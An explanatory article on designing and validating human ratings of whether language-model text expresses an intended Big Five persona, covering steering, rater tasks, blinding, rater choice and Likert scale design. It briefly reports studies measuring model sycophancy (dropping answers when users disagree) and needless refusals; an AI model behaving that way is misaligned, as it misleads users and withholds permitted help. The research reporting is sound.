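# Human ratings of whether generated text matches an intended persona: scale design, rater agreement and validity

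## What a persona rating measures

A persona rating is a person's judgement of how closely a language model's text matches the character it was asked to play. Typically, a researcher tells a model "You are a character who is extroverted" and asks it for a personal story of about 800 words. A reader who has not seen the instruction then rates the writer's extraversion from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a match. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this procedure in *PersonaLLM*, but their instruction named five traits at once.

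*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now play companion chatbots, game characters and synthetic survey respondents. The obvious way to check whether a character came out as intended is to ask readers to rate it. The same rating can support a claim about the readers, the text or the model, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Personas and the Big Five

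A persona is the character that developers instruct, train or steer a model to present. They can define it by traits (such as "extroverted"), facts (such as being a shopkeeper's daughter) or a role (such as salesperson). The target trait is the one the developers tried to produce in the text, and they score the ratings against it.

Researchers usually take their target traits from the Big Five, a model in personality psychology that places people on five broad dimensions. Each dimension is a continuum, but persona prompts tend to name only its ends.

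| Dimension | Someone high on it | Someone low on it | Prompt words in Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | visits an exhibition of art she has never heard of | orders the same dish at the same restaurant | open / closed to experience |
| Conscientiousness | plans a trip hour by hour | pays bills after the final reminder | conscientious / unconscientious |
| Extraversion | talks to strangers all evening | goes home early to read | extroverted / introverted |
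| Agreeableness | trusts people and helps them | is rude and suspicious | agreeable / antagonistic |
| Neuroticism | lies awake over a small mistake | shrugs the mistake off | neurotic / emotionally stable |

The simplest way to produce a persona is to write it into the prompt. Fine-tuning takes more work because developers continue the model's training on examples of how the character talks, so the persona no longer depends on an instruction. In steering, developers add a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to each word) while it generates text, and a coefficient sets the strength. In *PERSONA* (2026), that coefficient runs from −1 to +2 for each of the ten trait poles.

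With any of these methods, the text may not fully express the intended trait. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.2 with one high trait at a time and had a second language model score the dialogues in place of a human rater. The prompts clearly raised the scores for openness and neuroticism but had less effect on those for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

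### Three claims behind one number

Suppose the story contains the sentence "I love parties", but the model that wrote it shows no sociability in any other task. In a simulated office it never starts a conversation, and when it can choose between working alone and joining a group, it always works alone. A reader who has seen only the story gives the story a 5.

That 5 is good evidence that this reader perceives extraversion, and with enough readers it becomes evidence about readers in general. The perceived trait is the trait level that a reader attributes to the writer. It is a fact about the audience, so nothing else the model does can make it false. Some researchers deliberately claim no more than this. Nagao and colleagues write that they want to estimate an agent's traits as "perceived from its generated utterances", not its "true" personality, and add that their automatic judge may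 not perceive the same traits as human readers. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD profiles, similarly defines an observer's rating as a measure of whether an outside rater would identify the conversation as consistent with the specified persona.

A claim about signs in the text, by contrast, can be tested without readers, since software can count the words "love" and "parties". Signs and perceptions often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A story may contain signs that readers overlook, such as the slight preference for "we" over "I" that Jiang and colleagues found in the stories of GPT-4's extroverted personas. Readers may also perceive a trait that no developer asked for, because an agent's role can create the impression by itself. When Nagao and colleagues specified no trait, their agents still scored higher on conscientiousness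 as salespeople or customers than as chat partners, and higher on openness as chat partners.

Psychologists usually mean something more by a trait: a disposition, or tendency to behave in a characteristic way across many situations. The party story is almost no evidence of a disposition, because it is one piece of behaviour and the rest of the model's conduct suggests the opposite. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turned this requirement into a procedure. It used 27,803 recorded runs of 80 models and counted a feature of behaviour as trait-like only if it was stable across runs of the same task, if differences between models carried over from one task to another, and if it separated the models from one another. A fondness for parties that appeared in only one story would fail the cross-task requirement. The procedure concerns the model's own habits,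 whereas a prompted persona lasts only as long as the prompt. Claiming that a persona has a sociable disposition would therefore mean claiming that the model acts sociably in many kinds of task for as long as the persona is in place.

The party example is only slightly artificial. Two studies found the gap it depends on, between how a model describes its character and how it acts in that character, though neither asked people to rate a story. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire answers moved strongly in that direction (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but their sycophancy, here the tendency to drop an answer when a user disagrees, barely moved (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Zhang and colleagues had six models play characters from 40 stories. In interviews the characters stayed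 recognisably themselves from beginning to end, yet the persona changed how hard a character pushed at fewer than one decision point in five. Some of this lack of change is harmless, since on three choices in four the model's default was already within what the persona would accept.

### The instruction as the right answer

Psychologists have long studied how well strangers read personality. They can measure a human author's personality without looking at the text, but persona researchers have no such independent measure. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, each person being judged filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and up to three relatives or friends did the same about that person. The researchers averaged the self-report with the others' reports and checked strangers' impressions against the result.

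Such a standard is imperfect. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* assumes that a true answer about a person exists in principle, but that researchers can only approach it by checking whether self-reports agree with other people's reports, whether those other people agree among themselves, and whether a judgement predicts behaviour. But the standard is independent of the text, so it can show when readers judge poorly. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, ratings of extraversion from online chat correlated with self-reports at only 0.16, compared with 0.42 after an offline conversation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

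For generated text, the right answer is usually the persona the model was instructed to express. In *FATE-5* (2026), two agents with random target profiles talk for ten turns, and a rater picks the one that expresses more of a given trait. The rater is correct if the choice matches the "ground-truth ordering of the two target scores", which the researchers assigned before the conversation. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) relies on a similar standard. The researchers alter replies that fit a persona so that they express a different trait, which makes the new replies inconsistent with the persona "by construction". Human annotators then checked the contrast on a small sample.

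With this way of scoring, researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model failed to express the trait or the readers failed to notice it. If the model ignores the word "extroverted" and writes about a solitary afternoon with a book, a reader who gives the story a 2 has read it correctly, but the researcher marks her wrong. A high score is easier to interpret because, chance aside, it means that the model expressed the trait in the prompt and the readers noticed it.

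The closest human parallel is probably acting. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of research on judging people from short samples of behaviour, mentions studies in which researchers assign someone an emotion to pose. A judge who names the assigned emotion is correct, whether or not the person felt it.

Jiang and colleagues gave the model a personality questionnaire and compared its answers with readers' ratings. Those answers are a less independent standard than a friend's answers about a human author, which draw on years of watching that person do other things. The model's answers and its story both come from the same instruction, so agreement between them may show only that the model followed it twice.

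### Facts, quality and likeability

A study has to keep readers' opinions about other qualities of the text out of its score for the target trait. Consistency with the persona's stated facts is easy to confuse with expressing the trait, since people call both "staying in character". If the persona is an outgoing nurse with two brothers and the story mentions a sister, the story contradicts a stated fact but may still portray the nurse as outgoing. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each character two questions about knowledge, two about relationships and five about traits and values, and scored each group separately.

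Writing quality also needs its own scale. Raters in *FATE-5* score a dialogue's naturalness separately from its traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) has a stricter design, in which three annotators compared pairs of texts. When they judged which text showed more of the trait, the pairs included only texts with high coherence scores, so that no text would lose just for being garbled. When they judged coherence, the pairs included only texts that expressed the trait strongly. The idea is sound, but the check is small, with ten pairs per persona for each question.

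Likeability causes a subtler problem, because some target traits are unpleasant. Jiang and colleagues had readers rate likeability on a separate scale and let them leave comments. One reader, who did not know that the author was a language model, wrote, "The writer seems like he is not really fun to be around." If the target trait was antagonism, that comment suggests the text conveyed it successfully. A rater who gives low marks to every disagreeable character would penalise text for matching the intended persona.

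### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is across raters or occasions. Validity is how well the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A measure can be highly reliable but have no validity. The textbook chapter *Psychological Measurement* gives the example of measuring self-esteem by the length of people's index fingers. The length would be the same next week, but it has no bearing on self-esteem.

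Less absurd cases occur with language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of such models, such as needless refusals, and put every item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five scales with excellent internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely the items on a scale are related, was at least 0.93 on each. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters put it almost two standard deviations above average in guardedness. The human ratings were noisy, but Contreras calculated that they were still reliable enough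 to allow correlations of between 0.55 and 0.78. Only the verbosity scale came near that range, with a correlation of 0.40 and a wide margin of error.

In that study, the questionnaire failed when judged against human ratings. Human ratings can fail in the same way if someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (AERA et al., 2014) applies validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not to the test itself. Suppose ten readers all give the party story a 5. Their score is reliable, and a game studio that wants the narrator to come across as outgoing can use it as it stands. A research group that wants the same model to stand in for extraverted people in a simulated workplace needs to know how the model behaves there, which the ten readers have not seen.

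## The task given to raters and what they are told

The 5 that ten readers gave the party story means little unless we know what they were asked, because different questions can lead to the same score. Readers asked how well the story fits an extroverted character start from the trait and check the text against it, while those asked to describe the writer start from the text and may never think of extraversion.

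### One text under five tasks

Suppose developers tell a model to be extroverted and then ask it about its weekend. It answers, "I'd planned a quiet Saturday, but I invited the neighbours in and we sang until two." Researchers could present that answer to a rater in at least five ways.

| Task | What the rater does | What the result can support | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct match | Says how well the answer fits an extroverted character | People who know the persona accept the text as an example of it | Looking for signs of the named trait; agreeing too easily |
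| Blind inference | Rates the writer on all five traits without knowing the target | Readers perceive extraversion without a hint | Guessing at traits the text barely touches |
| Choosing the persona | Picks the writer's persona from a list, such as a party host and a shy librarian | The text separates these particular personas | Matching a single word or fact |
| Comparing two texts | Reads the answer next to one from the unprompted model and picks the more extroverted | The prompt moved the text in the intended direction | Picking whichever text is longer or odder |
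| Questionnaire about the chatbot | Talks to the model, then rates it on a personality questionnaire | The whole exchange left an impression of extraversion | Letting a general liking colour every trait |

Direct match gives the rater the most information. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants set a chatbot's personality with sliders, used it for a task and then rated how well its responses reflected "the personality traits you selected". The question just before it was whether they had noticed any difference after adjusting the sliders, which hinted that there should be one. A high score shows that users felt the sliders worked, which may be all a slider designer needs to know, but it is weak evidence that someone who did not know the settings would notice the trait.

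Sometimes, though, a rater has to know the persona. In *DynSess* (2026), three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models, each playing eight characters, and scored role consistency from 1 to 5. A rater can't judge whether a model playing a shopkeeper's daughter has stayed in character without knowing that this is its role.

A questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because it covers traits that the developers never tried to change. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a chat between a person and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), a Big Five questionnaire with two items per trait. The agreeable chatbot averaged 5.00 for agreeableness and the non-agreeable one 2.38, so the manipulation worked. But the agreeable chatbot also scored higher on conscientiousness (5.50 against 4.33) and emotional stability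 (5.39 against 3.33), and participants thought it more intelligent. Its replies may have sounded more careful and calm, or participants may have rated it higher on other traits because they liked it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Researchers can weaken a halo effect by having raters judge each quality in a separate task, though running several tasks costs more. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes evidence that ratings of different qualities become less correlated with this approach. Live conversation complicates rating further because each rater's messages draw different replies, so no two raters judge quite the same text.

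### Two early designs

Researchers were collecting such ratings long before large language models. *PERSONAGE* (Mairesse and Walker, 2007) describes a program that recommends and compares restaurants and has 29 adjustable parameters, such as how many facts to mention and how often to insert "you know". Mairesse and Walker based the introverted and extraverted settings on psychologists' findings about how people talk. Three expert judges read 240 of the program's utterances and imagined that a friend had said each one when asked to recommend a restaurant. For each utterance, they answered the two TIPI questions on extraversion, which gave a score from 1 to 7.

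The judges rated 20 sets of 12 utterances. The utterances in a set drew on the same facts and appeared in random order. Two came from introverted settings, two from extraverted settings and eight from random ones. Utterances from introverted settings averaged 2.96 and those from extraverted settings 5.98. When Mairesse and Walker split the scale at its midpoint of 4, 89.2% of the ratings fell in the intended half. This probably means 214 of 240 individual ratings (three judges, 80 utterances), since no whole number out of 80 gives 89.2%. The judges' averaged scores were fairly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 (1 is perfect).

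Two features of the design make the 89.2% harder to interpret. Utterances from random settings averaged 5.02, so the program sounded somewhat extraverted by default. This made it easier for the extraverted utterances to reach the upper half. The judges also read all 12 utterances in a set before rating any of them, so they could compare a terse recommendation with a gushing one, which a customer who hears only one can't do. Mairesse and Walker (2011) later reported in *Trainable Generation of Personality Traits* that people had perceived the extremes of all five traits in utterances from this version of the program.

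In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tested persona detection with a choice instead of a rating. They gave chatbots profiles of about five short sentences, such as "I like to ski". A crowd worker chatted with one of the chatbots, believing it was another worker, and rated its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. The worker then saw two profiles, the chatbot's own and a random one, and picked the one more likely to belong to the chat partner.

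| Chat partner | Profile given? | Share of correct choices | Consistency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | yes | 0.95 | 4.36 |
| Model that selects stored replies | yes | 0.81 | 3.44 |
| Model that selects stored replies | no | 0.59 | 3.36 |
| Model that writes its own replies | yes | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Model that writes its own replies | no | 0.51 | 2.98 |

With 100 dialogues per model, giving the reply-selecting model a profile raised detection in the choice task by about three and a half standard errors, but raised consistency on the rating scale by less than half a standard error. This is partly because the workers rated consistency by whether the partner contradicted itself, and a model without a profile can also avoid contradictions.

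But the test mostly concerned facts and hobbies, so raters could identify a model's profile from a mention of skiing even if the model had shown no personality. When Zhang, Dinan and colleagues collected conversations between people, they guarded against copying by using software that rejected messages that trivially copied the profile. The random alternative also made the choice easy, because two profiles picked at random, such as a skier and a painter with four children, are rarely similar. Choosing between an extroverted, tidy character and an extroverted, messy one would be a harder test of personality.

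A model without a persona will not necessarily score 0.5 either. Three models that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues had trained on film subtitles, without profiles, scored between 0.35 and 0.42. It is safer to run a model without a persona and use its score as the baseline. Human-written text can provide the upper end of the range. In *PersonaEval* (2025), people read dialogue from novels, scripts and transcripts and picked the speaker's role from four candidates. They were right 90.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so even good writers do not always make a character identifiable from a short passage.

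### Current practice

No single rating format dominates today. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. In recent persona studies, an automatic judge often scores most of the text and human raters check a sample.

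*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses one of the more careful versions of that check. Reviewers saw 320 pairs of outputs, one from a steered model and one from the same model without steering, and answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The order of the two outputs was random. The question also varied at random, naming the quality the researchers had steered towards about half the time and its opposite otherwise. This helps expose a reviewer who can't recognise extraversion and simply picks the stranger text, which is usually the steered one. That reviewer would usually be right if the question were always "Which is more extroverted?", but is right only about half the time when half the questions are "Which is more introverted?"

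How researchers choose the pairs matters as much as how they word the question. Annotators in *Steering at the Source* compared two equally coherent texts, one that an automatic judge had scored above 80 for the trait and one it had scored between 10 and 30. Readers who can tell these apart may still be unable to tell a 60 from a 50, a distinction that a developer adjusting the strength of a persona may need.

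### What naming the target does

Suppose three raters read the answer about singing until two, each judging it against a different trait. The rater given "extroverted" might notice the neighbours, the one given "unconscientious" the dropped plan, and the one given "agreeable" the invitation. All three could rate the fit as 4 and point to evidence in the text. A researcher who collected only the extraversion rating would not learn that the other two were just as high. Having raters also judge some texts against traits the texts were not meant to express would reveal this.

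Raters who are told the target also learn what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, applied the idea to generated text, mostly through invented examples. The strongest evidence they cited comes from research on computer interfaces, where participants shown two products tended to prefer the one they knew the interviewer had developed, even when it was worse. They added that payment gives crowd workers another reason to please the researcher. They gave "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" as an example of a leading question and suggested the neutral alternative of asking how the two compare. "How much more extroverted is A?" would be leading in the same way.

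What people are told about a language model can still affect their ratings after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked on three tasks with one of six models. They first read a page that described the model accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using it, people who read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who read the deflated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after people used the model but did not close, although the quality of the finished work depended only on which model they had used. The descriptions were about ability, so the result applies to personality only by analogy. Still, a persona rater who reads one short story has less chance to correct a false expectation than someone who has finished three tasks.

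Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It inflates the score when every statement describes the target, as in "This character is extroverted". Researchers can cancel this effect by including statements about the opposite pole. The TIPI has one item for "extraverted, enthusiastic" and one for "reserved, quiet", which is reverse-scored by subtracting the answer from 8. Suppose a rater's real opinion is 5 on the extraverted item and 3 on the reserved one. The 3 reverses to 5, so her average is 5. If she agrees one point too readily with both items, she answers 6 and 4. The 4 stays a 4 after reversal, so her average is still 5, whereas the extraverted item alone would have given 6.

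Examples in the instructions can distort ratings too. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence on an open-ended numeric scale. 41 of them also saw a reference reply with a value of 100. These workers gave ratings closer to 100 than the others did, and generally agreed more with one another. Raters in a persona study who see a sample text marked "5 for extraversion" might also agree more, but this would not mean they had become better at recognising extraversion.

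### Four things a study can hide

Researchers often call a rating "blind" without saying what they hid from the raters. They can hide the target trait, the trait's name, the method that generated the text or the fact that a machine wrote it, and each choice guards against a different problem.

Hiding the target persona keeps raters from checking the text against it. The *PERSONAGE* judges did not know which setting had produced an utterance, but they could easily guess that extraversion was being varied because their personality questions covered only that trait. Jiang and colleagues' readers rated all five traits, which hides the target better.

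Hiding the trait's name prevents disagreements about what the name means. Someone who takes "open" to mean frank will rate a blunt character high on openness, although psychologists mean something closer to curiosity. A study can describe the trait without naming it, as in *FATE-5*, or not mention it at all. The annotators in *PersonaManifold* (2026) saw responses from three personas, without any descriptions, and decided which of two behaved more like the third. Their choices agreed with the automatic similarity measure 86.1% of the time, even though the researchers counted "cannot tell" as a disagreement. However, the choices don't show what the annotators responded to. Two personas may seem alike because both are anxious or because both write long answers.

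Raters who aren't told how a text was generated may still be able to infer it from the writing. The reviewers in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* did not know which output came from steering or how strong the steering was, but a reviewer may work this out if steering makes sentences clumsy. Mairesse and Walker's utterances differed visibly in this way. Their judges found the extraverted utterances more natural (5.78 out of 7) than the introverted ones (4.93) and the random ones (4.51). Researchers can check for this problem by asking raters, once they have finished, to guess which method produced each text.

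Hiding AI authorship from raters is not always right. The crowd workers in the persona-detection test thought they were talking to a person, and Jiang and colleagues found that readers recognised personas less well when they knew the author was a language model. People who use a companion chatbot know it is an AI, so raters should know too if the study makes a claim about how those users perceive it.

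### Who the raters are

Mei and colleagues found that half of the studies that reported their raters' backgrounds had recruited people described as domain experts. About 31% had recruited students, and 13% had used the paper's own authors. Of all the papers, 29% did not report raters' backgrounds.

The best group of raters depends on the claim being tested. If a game studio wants players to find a character outgoing, it needs raters like its players, who may have their own idea of what outgoing means. Training in psychology would make the raters less representative of those players. To judge whether a text shows signs of conscientiousness as psychologists define it, raters need to know the definition. The annotators in *PersonaManifold* had all taken courses in personality psychology and psychometrics, which suits that purpose. It is hard to say how far the two groups' ratings would differ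 without a trial that gives both the same persona texts.

Using a paper's own authors as raters is the hardest choice to defend, because they know the hypothesis and, after months of reading their model's output, may recognise its style even without labels. Selecting raters for their agreement causes a less obvious problem. To rate how natural the dialogues were, *PersonaManifold* kept the three of six annotators who had agreed most with one another on the earlier task. This probably reduced noise, but such a panel can't show how much ordinary readers would disagree.

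Training has a similar trade-off. Before rating, the annotators in *DynSess* attended a session explaining the four qualities and the scoring criteria, which should stop one person from treating "consistency" as grammar and another as loyalty to the role. But careless training can also bias raters in favour of the model being tested. In one example from Schoch and colleagues, a researcher's model ends every sentence with a full stop, and the instructions describe sentences with full stops as more formal. Researchers would make the same mistake in a persona study if they taught raters that extroverts use exclamation marks and then tested a model that uses many.

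Raters' language background matters in principle because many signs of personality are subtle. *PERSONAGE* relied on "err", "sort of" and "you know", whose tone a less fluent reader might miss. *Steering at the Source* used three non-native English speakers and gives impartiality as the reason, but a rater is impartial if she has no stake in the result, whatever her first language. The study did not compare them with native speakers, so their language background may have had no effect on its results. The language of questionnaire items also matters. In *Toward a Universal Concept of Artificial Personality* (2025), a study of a robot arm's perceived personality, participants used a validated Italian version of a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

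### Attention and order

The robot study also told participants to answer 5 on one item to show they were paying attention. Such an item catches people who click at random, but someone can pass it after only skimming the text they are supposed to judge. *From Fixed to Flexible* used a more demanding check, requiring participants to summarise what the chatbot had told them in at least 50 characters before they rated it.

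Online studies now have to check that a person is answering. Morabito and colleagues put a button on each task page that browser-controlling software could detect but people could not see. They also hid keywords in the page's code, searched the conversation logs for them, and added three attention checks to the surveys. After reviewing every submission without knowing which description the participant had read, they replaced ten participants. In persona studies, a worker who pastes the story into a chatbot and copies its answer turns a human rating into an automatic one. Yet Mei and colleagues found that only 6% of papers described any filtering of the data, and only 22% described any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings.

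Question order can influence answers in at least two ways. A question can prime raters for the next, like the one about sliders in *From Fixed to Flexible*, and raters can tire. Workers in Santhanam and colleagues' study each evaluated 50 sets of replies, and both the time they took and their experience of similar studies were related to how consistent their ratings were. Random order, which the robot study used for its questionnaire items, spreads these effects across the items, so the same trait is not always rated last, when raters are most tired. It does not remove the effects from any one person's answers.

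### Reporting standards

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them, and many don't. Schoch and colleagues examined 51 human evaluations from 2019 and 2020 and found that eight gave the wording of the questions. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for only 18.7%. They gave less detail about tasks that evaluated models than about tasks that built datasets. When a paper doesn't mention training, readers can't tell whether the raters had any.

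The most detailed current standard is the datasheet in *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025). Its predecessor, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), already included questions about recruitment, training and practice. The new version has separate entries for whether raters were experts, were paid, knew the authors or were authors themselves. It also has entries for what raters saw on the screen and for the name and definition they were given for each quality. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, so that the design is recorded before anyone sees the results.

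Kunilovskaya and colleagues propose a shorter list of minimum details to report, including recruitment, the number of raters per item, training, language proficiency, pay, quality control and access to the guidelines. Neither list is specific to personas, so a persona study should also state whether its raters knew the target trait. Publishing the exact questions often makes this clear. *From Fixed to Flexible* includes its full questionnaire in an appendix, where the phrase "the personality traits you selected" shows that its raters knew the target traits.

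## Designing the rating scale: points, anchors and the middle option

In 1932 Rensis Likert introduced a way of measuring attitudes with several statements about the same subject. People said how far they agreed with each statement, and the researcher turned the answers into numbers and added them up. A reader could judge a writer's extraversion this way by rating four statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Suppose the reader gives 5 to "The writer seeks out company", 4 to "The writer talks easily to strangers", 2 to "The writer prefers to be alone" and 1 to "The writer soon tires of crowds". The last two statements describe an introvert, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6, which turns them into 4 and 5. The total is 18 out of 20.

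Each statement is a Likert item, and the set of four is a Likert scale. Researchers who evaluate generated text usually use "Likert scale" to mean a single question with five answers. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) mentions the difference in a footnote but otherwise uses the term loosely. The difference matters because the best arguments for averaging Likert data are about totals over several items.

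### One question or several

If raters answer a single question about a trait, the whole rating depends on how they understand one word. A rater who takes "extroverted" to mean loud will give a low rating to a soft-spoken host who invites the whole street. With four statements, she can still record that the host seeks company. Several statements also cover more of a trait. Conscientiousness includes tidiness, punctuality and persistence, and a character can have one without the others. However, using several statements takes raters longer, since four for each of the Big Five traits make 20 per story.

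Reverse-worded items offset the tendency to agree with everything, and they can also reveal contradictory answers. Toomela (2025), in *If Gordon Allport was right*, discusses two items from a widely used personality questionnaire, "I really enjoy talking to people" and "I do not get much pleasure from chatting with people", each scored from 0 to 4. Someone who strongly agrees with both gets 4 for the first and, after reversal, 0 for the second. Someone who answers "neutral" to both gets 2 for each. Both people total 4, so the total alone can't distinguish contradictory answers from neutral ones.

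Toomela separates such cases with a consistency index. Each answer on the extraverted side counts as +1, each on the introverted side as −1 and each neutral answer as 0. The index is the absolute value of the sum divided by the number of non-neutral answers. It is 0 for the person who agreed with both statements and 1 for someone whose answers all point the same way. In samples of 870 and 1,423 people describing themselves, contradictory answers were related to whether an item mentioned a particular situation, which suggests that they were not just careless. A persona rater may also have a good reason to give contradictory answers. If a story opens at a party and ends with three happy days alone in a cabin, the rater can truthfully agree that the writer seeks company and that the writer likes solitude.

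### Points, poles and labels

A scale with more points lets raters record finer differences, but only if they can see those differences. The *PERSONAGE* judges had seven points and Jiang and colleagues' readers had five, and neither study compared the two lengths. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did compare them, using a pair of language models to rate answers to medical questions. The pair scored 0.263 with five points and 0.254 with seven, so the longer scale brought no gain. This is weak evidence about human raters, because the researchers averaged the points on each scale, weighted by the probabilities the models gave them, and so got decimal ratings from both scales, whereas a person who hesitates between 3 and 4 has to choose one.

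A rating scale can be one-sided, running from "not at all extroverted" to "very extroverted", or two-sided, running from "very introverted" to "very extroverted". Two-sided scales suit the Big Five because each dimension has two poles, but their midpoint is harder to interpret. It can mean that the writer shows signs of both poles or of neither, whereas the midpoint of a one-sided scale suggests a moderate amount of the trait. Asking two one-sided questions, "How outgoing does the writer seem?" and "How reserved does the writer seem?", distinguishes these cases. The party-and-cabin story would get high ratings on both questions, and a recipe would get low ratings on both.

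Agree/disagree items mix up the strength of a trait with the rater's certainty. A rater who strongly agrees that "the writer is extroverted" may think the writer is extremely extroverted, or may be very sure that the writer is somewhat extroverted. A rater who disagrees may think the writer is introverted or about average. The question "How extroverted does the writer seem?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", measures only strength. Researchers can ask about certainty separately.

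Many scales label only the endpoints, so raters must decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 means, and researchers can choose their own interpretation afterwards. *Male Choice Hypothesis*, a critique of research on mate choice, describes a series of papers that labelled only 1 and 5 and then counted 3, 4 and 5 as agreement, so anyone who had used 3 to mean "neither" was counted as supporting the hypothesis. Raters also seem to find the intermediate points hardest. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model reported less confidence in their intermediate ratings. Labelling every point at least gives raters a shared understanding of the options.

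### What a 3 can mean

Suppose four raters each read one sentence by a different character and rate the writer's conscientiousness. All four could reasonably answer 3.

| What the rater means by 3 | The sentence she has read |
|---|---|
| Average | "I usually do the washing-up before bed." |
| Mixed signals | "I filed my tax return in January and forgot to collect my son on Friday." |
| No evidence | "The lake was grey this morning." |
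| "I cannot tell" | "Ask anyone how punctual I am." |

The sentence about punctuality may be a boast or a joke, so the rater has evidence but can't interpret it. A developer would respond differently to each of these four 3s. If the character seems average, the persona may need a stronger instruction. If there is no evidence, the model may need a question whose answer could show how conscientious the character is.

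In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked follow-up questions of respondents who had chosen the midpoint on attitude questions. The vast majority turned out to have no opinion and had chosen the midpoint to avoid admitting it. Moving these answers to "don't know" significantly changed the results. Persona raters have less to be embarrassed about because they are judging someone else's character, but paid raters may feel that "I don't know" looks like shirking.

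Other respondents have a definite view but choose the middle because no other option on the scale matches it. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* reports a test of a German questionnaire with hospital patients, in which the midpoint was labelled "undecided". One patient objected that he was not undecided but had a clear opinion. Another pointed out that some staff acted one way and some another. The researchers changed the label to "partly", and nobody in the next round had a problem with it.

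Raters also default to the middle option when they judge personality from text. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes a study in which 49 student annotators judged people's traits from a limited number of their statements. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the students and ChatGPT differed, often one had chosen "average" and the other above or below average. They made opposite judgements in only 1.75% of cases.

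Removing the middle option forces raters to take a side. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), annotators used a four-point scale to say which of two messages showed more warmth or competence. Their agreement on which message to choose ranged from substantial to nearly perfect. A forced choice makes sense when two texts differ, but with a single text it makes raters score an average character as slightly conscientious or slightly careless. It also isn't clear that a midpoint does much harm. *Psychometric evaluation and comparison of three questionnaire versions measuring “Positive Health”*, a German study of older adults, found no clear tendency towards the middle in its five-option version, though it still recommended the six-option version.

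A better remedy is a separate "cannot tell" option. When Pew Research Center let Americans and Australians say that they had never heard of certain world leaders, more people said so, and these answers tended to replace moderate ones. However, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) describes the possibility that some respondents who have a real opinion may choose such an option to avoid thinking. A researcher can guard against this by asking anyone who chooses "cannot tell" for a reason, so that choosing it is no quicker than giving a rating.

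"Cannot tell" should not be recorded as a 3. Wetzelhütter (2020) surveyed 1,282 people about student participation for *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?* and found that those who chose "don't know" may not have had a neutral opinion. Suppose six of ten raters give a story a 4 for conscientiousness and the other four can't tell. Counting those four as 3s gives an average of 3.6, which wrongly suggests that all ten raters saw mild conscientiousness. Leaving them out gives 4.0, but hides that four raters couldn't judge. Reporting both the 4.0 average and the four missing judgements is clearer.

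### Rewriting an item for conscientiousness

The question "Going only by this text, what does the writer do about tasks that he or she has taken on?" is a better item than the statement "The writer is a highly organised and reliable person". Many people would write the statement at a first attempt, with five points and labels only on 1 ("disagree strongly") and 5 ("agree strongly").

| Answer | Anchor |
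|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves them undone |
| 2 | Finishes a few, usually late |
| 3 | Finishes some on time and lets others slide |
| 4 | Finishes nearly all of them on time |
| 5 | Finishes them on time even when it is inconvenient |
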